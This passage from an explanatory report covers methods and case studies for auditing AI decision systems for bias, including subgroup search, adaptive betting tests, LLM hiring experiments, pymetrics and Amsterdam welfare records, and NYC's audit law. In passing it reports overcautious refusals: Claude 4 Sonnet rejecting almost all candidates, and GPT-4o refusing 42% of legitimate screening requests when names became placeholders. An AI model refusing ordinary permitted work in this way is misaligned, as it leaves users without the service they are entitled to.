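where $\alpha(g)$ is the subgroup's share of the population, $\beta(g)$ is the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. The lender's group B makes up 40% of applicants and has a gap of 9 points, which gives 0.036. Ten applicants whom the lender refuses without exception give only 0.00064. The weighting keeps tiny, noisy subgroups from dominating the search, but it also means that severe mistreatment of a few people barely counts.

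Software can check 3,124 subgroups one at a time, but twenty yes-or-no attributes would produce about 3.5 billion. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to a familiar machine learning problem, so the auditor can train a second model to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If this model picks out refused applicants noticeably better than chance, the people it picks out form a subgroup with an unusually high refusal rate. The auditor doesn't need access to the system's other inputs, or even to know what they are.

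This kind of learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple rules. Because of the equivalence, an auditor can't expect any fast algorithm to find the worst subgroup every time. Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often work well on real data, but if one of them finds nothing, it may have missed a subgroup.

Kearns and colleagues also used the auditor to train fairer systems. A learner proposes a system, the auditor finds the subgroup it treats worst, and the learner adjusts the system. This repeats until neither can improve. They ran this on a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in later experiments, common methods for correcting bias often equalised outcomes on single attributes but left substantial gaps across combinations of attributes, so the gerrymandering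 example was not an isolated case.

Kearns and colleagues defined subgroups by weighted sums of attributes, which can produce groups that nobody could describe in ordinary language. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) instead searches simple combinations of attributes, such as divorced applicants under 30, which a lender could recognise and act on. Subgroup algorithms can search only the attributes in the data, so they won't find bias related to parental leave if the lender has no field for it.

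### Letting each result guide the next test

Human testers usually try a case, notice something odd, and try more cases like it, rather than working through a list. This approach, called adaptive auditing, makes sense when an expert has to judge every output. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that practitioners often build test sets of only 10 to 50 cases this way.

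Ordinary p-values aren't valid for adaptive testing, because they assume that the tester fixed the number of cases in advance. A tester who looks at the results five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. A tester who keeps looking forever is certain to raise one. Adaptive testers also look for hard cases, so the failure rate they find doesn't estimate the system's average performance.

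Zhou and colleagues replace the p-value with a bet. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a certain share of all cases, 5% in their experiments, and on which the system's accuracy falls below a standard $q$. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that such a subgroup exists. In each round the auditor

1. picks a suspicious subgroup, using everything learned so far;
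2. draws a case at random from that subgroup and has the system's answer scored right or wrong;
3. multiplies the stake by the probability of that result if accuracy is some lower value, $q-\delta$, divided by its probability if accuracy is exactly $q$.

After $t$ cases the stake is

$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{p(Y_k;\,q-\delta)}{p(Y_k;\,q)}$$

where $Y_k$ is the score on case $k$. Suppose the standard is 85% and the auditor bets on 60%. A right answer multiplies the stake by 0.60/0.85, about 0.71. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.15, about 2.67. If the system is right exactly 85% of the time, these average out to 1, so the auditor expects no profit. If the system does better than that, the auditor expects to lose.

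In a system with no failure mode, every large enough subgroup meets the standard, so no choice of subgroup gives the auditor a favorable bet. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the results after every case, change strategy, and stop at any time while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5%. In the example, seven errors in 17 cases would bring the stake to about 29, enough to conclude that a failure mode exists.

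A fixed bet on 60% is inefficient if the system's true accuracy on the subgroup is 75% or 30%, so Zhou and colleagues let the auditor revise the bet using earlier results. They also spread the stake over many possible starting points, because an auditor who is still learning where to look will lose the first few rounds. Of the adaptive methods, the version with both refinements found failure modes most often.

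Passing an audit requires a second bet. The auditor sets a budget of cases for finding a weak spot (40 in the main experiments). After that, a separate stake grows whenever the system answers correctly on the subgroups the auditor finds most suspicious. If this stake reaches 20, the system passes, which means that the auditor failed to settle on a subgroup below the standard. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can usefully reach this verdict before the budget runs out, because an auditor who has found no weak spot might still find one on the next case.

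A pass means that this auditor failed to find a problem. It certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy is what Zhou and colleagues call asymptotically consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the strategy eventually settles on subgroups that fall below the standard. With such a strategy, passing becomes equivalent to having no failure mode as the budget grows without limit, though real budgets are finite. An auditor can meet this condition by sampling widely and refining a model of where the system fails, but may not meet it by following hunches.

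Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answered 448 hard science questions and made it worse at chemistry. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often missed the problem and passed the system, while adaptive auditors did much better. Zhou and colleagues report that an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations, but in this simulation the verdicts after 15 to 25 cases came from an "oracle" auditor that already knew which questions the system got wrong. That speed is realistic for confirming a strong suspicion, but not for a tester with no idea where to look.

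They also tried the method on real output from a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% on its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without having access to each item's category. The categories were types of information, not groups of patients, so the experiment tested the search method but did not measure bias.

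A lender would face an extra obstacle because it has no repayment records for the people it refused. An experienced loan officer would have to score those decisions and would bring their own biases to the scoring.

### Realistic detail in the prompt

Bias can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the applicant. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen CVs under instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open models' interview rates for otherwise identical Black and white candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. All four models became biased, and the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

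The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer just yes or no. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first removed the gaps, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top-10% condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's text contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the bias, but removing them made little difference. The bias was also not visible in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and the reasoning never mentioned either.

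The evidence is limited because the CVs came from a single field, information technology, and most prompts lacked the detailed job description that any real employer would include. The models are also more than a year old. Vohra and Ravikiran ran hiring tests on much newer models and found no significant gaps between groups.

Two experiments from 2026 partly replicate the result. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reused the same CVs, paired them with job descriptions, and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in the same direction. The models reasoned before answering, which may explain why the gaps were smaller. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) translated 60 CVs into the standard Japanese format and had five models rate them for jobs at fictional Japanese companies. Female names raised the score by 0.16 points on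 a ten-point scale, and an instruction to ignore gender barely reduced the effect. Neither experiment compared bare prompts with realistic ones, so they support the direction of the bias but not the claim that context brings it out.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used a privacy filter to replace each candidate's name with a placeholder, which removed nearly all of the gender gap. But the placeholder triggered GPT-4o's safety filter, and the model refused 42% of the requests. A test of the model alone would have missed this problem, and an employer who tested the model and the privacy filter separately might have approved both.

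### Test cases written by clinicians

People who know a field can think of failures that a general-purpose tester would miss. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students and engineers to write prompts that might make OpenAI's models fail. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They tried 376 prompts on four versions, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Medically trained reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 responses (20.1%) inappropriate. A third of those, or about 7% of all responses, involved bias.

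One participant asked for a short medical history of an invented patient, and the model added an unrequested social history. It gave a white patient a supportive husband, two children, a teaching job and a love of gardening. It described a Black patient as divorced and living alone, with strained family relationships and a love of playing basketball. A paired-input test that compared diagnoses or urgency ratings would have missed this because the stereotype was in the added text. Finding it took a reader who noticed that the text was irrelevant and offensive.

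These error rates are more useful for comparing versions than for estimating how often the models fail in ordinary use, since the participants were trying to make them fail. On 81 of the 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer and at least one newer version did not. A hospital that updates its model therefore can't rely on the old test results, even if the new model is better on average.

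Other medical test sets have similar strengths, but they are all limited by their writers' blind spots. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* reports bias rates of 0.26 to 0.33 for GPT-4o on questions about end-of-life care written to provoke biased answers. It also warns against assuming that doctors would do much better. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a set of 415 bias tests, of which three clinicians wrote 111 and physicians selected the rest from a public collection. Three clinicians also wrote the test set in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026). Three people can draw on a lot of experience, but they will share many blind spots, especially about patients they rarely see.

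### Test cases written by models

Language models can suggest possible biases far faster than a panel of experts. Arcuschin and colleagues built a system that does this for hiring, loans and university admissions. It sorts the applications into ten clusters and shows three from each to a language model, which suggests features that might sway a decision. For each suggestion, a model writes two versions of an application, with and without the feature. Another model discards suggestions whose edits also change something else, which removed 42% of them. The system then compares decisions on up to 2,500 pairs using McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. It checks the results in stages, with very strict thresholds at first, so it can stop early without inflating the false alarm rate.

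The system found biases that no one had asked about. In the loan task, two Gemma models approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often than informal ones, and three models favoured applicants who seemed fluent in English, by 2 to 5 points. Either bias could matter as much as a bias about names for the lender, which reads a paragraph from each applicant. The system leaves its users to decide whether these biases are unfair.

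Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for biases that models leave unstated, so the system drops any feature that a model often cites as a reason. In the admissions task, it reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast, largely because that model's responses openly discussed applicants' demographics. A user who mistook the report for a complete list of biases would have judged Grok the fairest of the seven models. To check the system's sensitivity, the researchers also instructed one model to discriminate secretly in various ways, and the system detected 85% of these planted biases.

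*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) suggests caution in relying on models to write test cases. The study gave six models 150 medical exam questions each and asked for the smallest realistic change that would make a particular wrong answer correct. Each model then rewrote the case and answered its own version. In one success, a model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) met the requirements. In 385 of the 672 failures, the model gave the same answer to the rewritten case as to the original. One model, for example, changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, which had no bearing on the question. In another 175 failures, the model changed too much of the case.

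The 25% figure comes from changing a case so that a specific new answer becomes correct, which is harder than changing a detail that should make no difference, so it doesn't show that three quarters of model-written bias tests are worthless. The same model also wrote and answered the cases, so some failures may be errors in answering rather than writing. The six models ranged from 10% to 63%, most were small or old, and other models judged the results with no clinician checking. Still, a model can write a fluent, plausible case that doesn't test what it should, and an automatic score may not reveal this.

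Simple scripts can go wrong too. In a second experiment, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues put a demographic phrase in front of each question, and 20.3% of the answers changed. But the script often inserted a fixed age of 45, so one case began with a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". Answers to such cases may have changed because the question was garbled rather than because the model was biased. Anyone who read even fifty of the test cases would have found the fault.

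When a tester has no real applications and invents them all, the conclusions apply to the invented population, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A failure the tester finds is real, but it may affect fewer people than the tests suggest. A pass covers only the kinds of applicant that the tester or the model invented.

### What a clean search rules out

Suppose the lender checks all 3,124 subgroups with the Bonferroni correction and flags none. In a subgroup of 1,000 applicants, the search had about a four-in-five chance of catching a gap of 8 percentage points, so a much larger gap is unlikely. In a subgroup of 100, the gap would have to be about 25 points to have the same chance of being caught. Finding no bias is therefore weaker evidence for small groups than for large ones, and the lender should report the smallest gap it was likely to detect in each. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for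 Fairness* (2025) similarly points out that ignoring this uncertainty produces false alarms in some groups and hides real harm in others.

Planting a known bias, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, is a good way to check whether a search works at all. It is weaker evidence that the search can find biases nobody has imagined, because whoever plants a bias has to imagine it first.

Whether a search tests how the system treats the lender's 300 parents can depend on luck. Suppose they are the only applicants who mention parental leave, 3% of the total, and a language model reads 30 applications at random before suggesting what to test. There is a 40% chance that none of the 30 mentions leave. The model might suggest testing for it anyway, from general knowledge about employment gaps. If it doesn't, the search will find nothing wrong with how the system treats parents, even if it tests thousands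 of pairs and corrects properly for every comparison.

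## Records of systems already in use

Tests on prepared inputs may not show how a system treats real applicants, because the applicants may differ from the test cases and an employer may use a different threshold or different instructions from the tester's. Outcome records list what the system decided for each real applicant, so an auditor can use them to count how many people it selected from each group. This also works for systems that a paired-input test can't assess, such as the lender's original formula, which never receives a name.

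Nobody controls who applies, so a gap between groups in the records may come from the system or from real differences between the applicants in each group.

### The four-fifths rule and its significance test

With more than two groups, the impact ratio compares the selection rate of each group, $g$, with that of the most selected group, $g'$:

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{g'}}$$

The cut-off of 0.8 is known as the four-fifths rule. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, generally treats a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. A low ratio is a reason to investigate an employer, who may still be able to justify the selection method.

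Small numbers can produce a low ratio by chance, so auditors usually add a significance test. With $n_g$ and $n_{g'}$ applicants in the two groups and $\hat p$ for the selection rate of both groups together, the test divides the gap by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{s_{g'} - s_g}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n_g} + \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n_{g'}}}$$

If the two groups were equally likely to be selected, $z$ would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time. For the lender's approval rates of 70% and 55%, with 6,000 applicants in group A and 4,000 in group B, $z$ is 15.3, so chance is not a serious explanation. With 60 and 40 applicants at the same rates, the ratio is still 0.79 but $z$ is only 1.5, and the lender could reasonably attribute the gap to chance.

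The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the job is. Selection rates of 5% and 4% give a ratio of 0.80, while rates of 95% and 94% give 0.99, although the gap is one percentage point in both cases. A first screening round that lets most people through can therefore easily satisfy the rule, even if the few people it rejects come mostly from one group.

### Two jobs that average out

Suppose the lender also hires staff, and a vendor's software screens the applicants for two jobs.

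| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 (against B) |
| Call-centre agent | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 (against A) |
| Both jobs together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, with a $z$ of 8.9, but an auditor who pools the two finds equal selection rates. The pooled result hides the disadvantage to group B applicants for the loan officer job.

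Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups that exists in neither job. Suppose the software selects 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for the other, regardless of group. If 900 of 1,000 people in group A apply for the easier job and 100 for the harder one, and the numbers are reversed for group B, the pooled selection rates are 74% for group A and 26% for group B, a ratio of 0.35. US guidelines avoid both mistakes by treating each job separately.

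### Four million applications through one vendor

It was hard to know how much this matters in practice until Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other employers, for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

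Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5, on average 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Employers can use the recommendations as they like, but a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at anyone pymetrics did not recommend.

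Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, which passes the rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar pooled analysis and also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. That left 772 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants. In 136 of them (17.6%), the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, 82 positions (10.62%) remained, of which about four should be false alarms. These 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications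 from that group. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of those applications. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of the tested positions showed adverse impact, and 14.74% of their applications went to such positions.

The two figures for Black applicants, 10.62% of positions and 25.87% of applications, differ partly because the test seldom detects a gap in a position with few applicants. The 10.62% figure is therefore probably too low an estimate of the share of models with a real gap.

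Pooling seems to have hidden these gaps mainly by averaging them with the smaller gaps in most positions, which pulled the average above the 0.8 line. Few jobs had a large gap in the other direction to offset the 82, since only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact on White applicants. Even grouping the positions by type of occupation hid the problem everywhere except in architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

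The result is more striking because pymetrics aims to remove bias from every model it builds. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers examined seven models and confirmed that the training constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see the development process and can't explain why this did not carry over to real applicants. One plausible reason is that the applicants differed from the people whose results pymetrics had used to check the model. A paired-input test would not have helped either, because a record of someone playing a game contains no name or pronoun to swap.

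About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count affected people who gave no race and could not test positions where too few applicants gave one. That argument is sound for the totals, but the selection rates could still be wrong, because people who report their race may play the games differently from people who don't.

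They also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Adverse impact can start a legal inquiry without such a measure, but it doesn't establish that an employer broke the law, and the records can't show whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. Results from game scores also don't necessarily apply to software that reads CVs.

### Rejection from every position

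Because each applicant had one identifier across all employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also follow people from one application to the next. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them.

Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance, so this figure needs a baseline. Bommasani and colleagues asked how often ten different, randomly chosen applicants, one for each position, would all be turned down if every position kept its own rejection rate. As a rough version for four applications, the average position turned down 41.8% of applicants, so four independent decisions would all be rejections about $0.418^4 \approx 3\%$ of the time. The observed share was 10%. It was also higher than the baseline for every other number of applications they checked.

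This can happen because an applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days. Someone who plays badly once applies to every pymetrics client with the same results during that time. In addition, 42 models each served more than one employer, and a rejection by one employer guaranteed a rejection by the others using the same model.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large American companies. The share of these applicants who heard back from no company was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may therefore be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary. Employers will tend to reject someone who is a poor fit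 for most jobs even when they decide independently. Without a measure of applicant quality, nobody can say how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

A further experiment, impractical with human recruiters, is more convincing because it compares different models' decisions on the same applicants. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and obtained usable results for 939 people. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. The researchers then counted only models that shared applicants with those the person had actually faced, as a rough proxy for the jobs that person might consider. Under this restriction, a person would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

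No single employer could have found this in its own records, and neither could an auditor who tested one model at a time. Each of ten employers might turn down a reasonable share of applicants while the same few people are turned down by all ten.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

The pymetrics records cover a system that employers had used for years. Amsterdam checked its own system at each stage before committing to it, so results exist for the same model before correction, after correction and in live use.

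Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, reports that the city trained the system on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check computed a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, when the system flagged an application, one employee would check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would decide the claim. But investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so a wrong flag can do harm even when the applicant eventually gets the money.

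The city had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
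| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of these rows suggest bias against foreigners. The last suggests bias against Dutch nationals, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city also measured the errors of the caseworkers whom the model was meant to replace, which few organisations do. By contrast, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

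Engineers then retrained the model with different weights on the past cases. Among applications that had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. They did the reverse for applications that had been in order. This weakened whatever link the model had learned between a foreign background and a faulty application. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared. The city stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

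In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at picking applications that deserved one. In early November an outside adviser recommended ending the project. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the adviser argued that the system carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and that its usefulness was too poorly established to justify that risk. Later that month the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

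Lighthouse Reports can explain part of the failure. More than half the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. A threshold chosen on such data will flag far too many ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Some of the measured bias may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants overall. If it wrongly flagged one sex 22% more often than the other, $z$ would be about 1.7, below the usual cut-off for significance. These proportions are invented, but they show that a pilot of this size can't distinguish a modest bias from noise. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" state that the system was not discriminating, and wanted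 perhaps another 12 months of testing. It was reasonable to require proof that the tool didn't discriminate, because it could send an investigator to someone's home. But when the pilot stopped, the city went back to caseworkers whose own record showed bias against women and Dutch nationals.

The reporters also found that the first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, which the city had not looked for, and that reweighting by nationality widened the gap. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the unusual arrangement that made this check possible. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the reporters sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned the totals. Other public bodies could copy this method, though it depends on trusting the officials to report honestly.

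### Systems that predict the wrong thing

Every error rate in the Amsterdam table depends on caseworkers' judgement of which applications warranted investigation. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been harsher on one group, the model would have learned to be harsher on that group too, and an audit that treated their labels as the truth would have counted the biased predictions as correct.

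In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the best-known case, software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, without using race, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

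This system would have passed the usual audits. A paired-input test would have shown no bias because race is not an input, and a calibration check would have shown none because the cost forecasts were accurate. The impact ratio would not have raised concern either, because the software selected Black patients at a higher rate than White patients. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off. If the software had ranked patients by health instead of cost, Black patients would have been 46.5% of those above the cut-off.

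Obermeyer and colleagues found this injustice by auditing records. They compared the software's scores with patients' diagnoses and test results, which the developer had not trained it to predict. With the developer, they then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. Critics of auditing take the case as evidence that a system can pass an audit that misses the main injustice in it. That criticism is decisive against an audit that checks a system only against its own target, but much weaker against one that has an independent measure of what the system is supposed to achieve.

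Often no measure exists of whether a system chose well. The pymetrics models learned to recognise people who play games like current employees, and those people may not be good workers. Even if every position had passed the four-fifths rule, the records would not show whether the models chose well. If an employer had hired its current staff partly out of favouritism, the model would be trained on a flawed target.

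### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a yearly bias audit to use automated tools in hiring or promotion. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines this as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, including a test of the tool's disparate impact. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary but, as Gerchick and colleagues note, the impact ratios don't have to reach 0.8 or any other figure.

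*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers under New York City's AI hiring law and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. Many of the employers that posted neither may still have been within the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or exempt from it.

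Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined.

The ratios that passed are less reassuring than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift a result. If a group has $a_{app}$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $a_{sel}$, and $x$ applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

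$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}$$

Suppose a tool selected 220 of the 400 applicants known to be in group B, or 55%, and 60% of the most selected group, for a ratio of 0.92. If the group of another 200 applicants is unknown, group B's true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 70%, and the ratio from 0.61 to 1.17. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in real audits that disclosed the number of unknowns could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because it assigns every unknown applicant to a single group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same make-up as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

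The law lets auditors use invented "test data" where real records are too few, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores did not measure anything about the tool. Audits with real data may still have little to do with the employer that posts them, because the rules let an auditor pool records from several employers. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to share underlying results. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits.

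The pymetrics study shows how misleading such pooling can be, because a pooled audit of those four million applications would have produced ratios of 0.90 and above. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position, and note that the worked example in the city's guidance appears to merge all positions.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Neither count covers employers that published no audit. The staff also phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls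 never reached the department.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had to rely on complaints because its resources were limited, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits for employers. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer review of the bias audits and more use of the city's technical staff. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the 17 the Comptroller had found.

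## The theory of when to hand a case to a person

Alongside audits, the lender needs a rule for choosing which applications a loan officer should read. The standard rule goes back to Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), which dealt with machines that read printed characters. Worn print and noise in the machine made some characters unclear, and the machine could either classify them anyway or reject them. Chow treated this choice as a problem of minimising expected loss, and developed the idea further in 1970.

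### Weighing an error against a review

Suppose a wrong decision costs the lender 500 dollars, whether it is a bad loan or a good customer turned away, and a loan officer's review costs 20. Suppose also, for now, that the officer is always right. If the system's decision has probability $p$ of being right, letting it stand costs $(1-p)\times 500$ on average, while escalating it costs 20. With $c_e$ for the cost of an error and $c_r$ for the cost of a review, the lender should escalate when

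$$(1-p)\,c_e > c_r, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1-\frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

The threshold is therefore 1 − 20/500, or 96%. A decision with 97% confidence has an expected loss of 15 dollars, so a 20-dollar review would cost more than it saves. At 90% confidence the expected loss is 50 dollars, and the review is worth paying for. The system should, on its own, approve cases with scores above 0.96 and refuse those with scores below 0.04, and pass everything in between to an officer.

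The threshold is as high as 96% because a review costs much less than an error. If a review cost 250 dollars, the threshold would be 50%. Confidence in a choice between two options never falls below that, so the lender would never escalate anything. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved in *Act or Escalate?* that when confidence is perfectly calibrated, this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost. The language models they tested varied widely in how closely they followed it.

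The two kinds of error seldom cost the same. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) accounts for this by choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost and escalating the case if that cost is higher than the cost of a review. Suppose a bad loan costs the lender 1,000 dollars, a wrongful refusal 250 and a review 20. Approving then costs less than a review only when the estimated probability of repayment is above 0.98, and refusing costs less only when it is below 0.08. The lender should therefore automate refusals more readily than approvals, which saves it money but means that more good customers are refused without human review. The rule minimises only the costs the lender enters, so if the lender leaves out the applicant's own loss, the thresholds will ignore it.

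### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Real officers make mistakes. If an officer is wrong in 5% of cases and those errors also cost 500 dollars, escalating a case costs 20 + 0.05 × 500 = 45 dollars, and the threshold falls to 1 − 45/500, or 91%. With $a$ for the reviewer's accuracy, the lender should escalate when

$$p < a - \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

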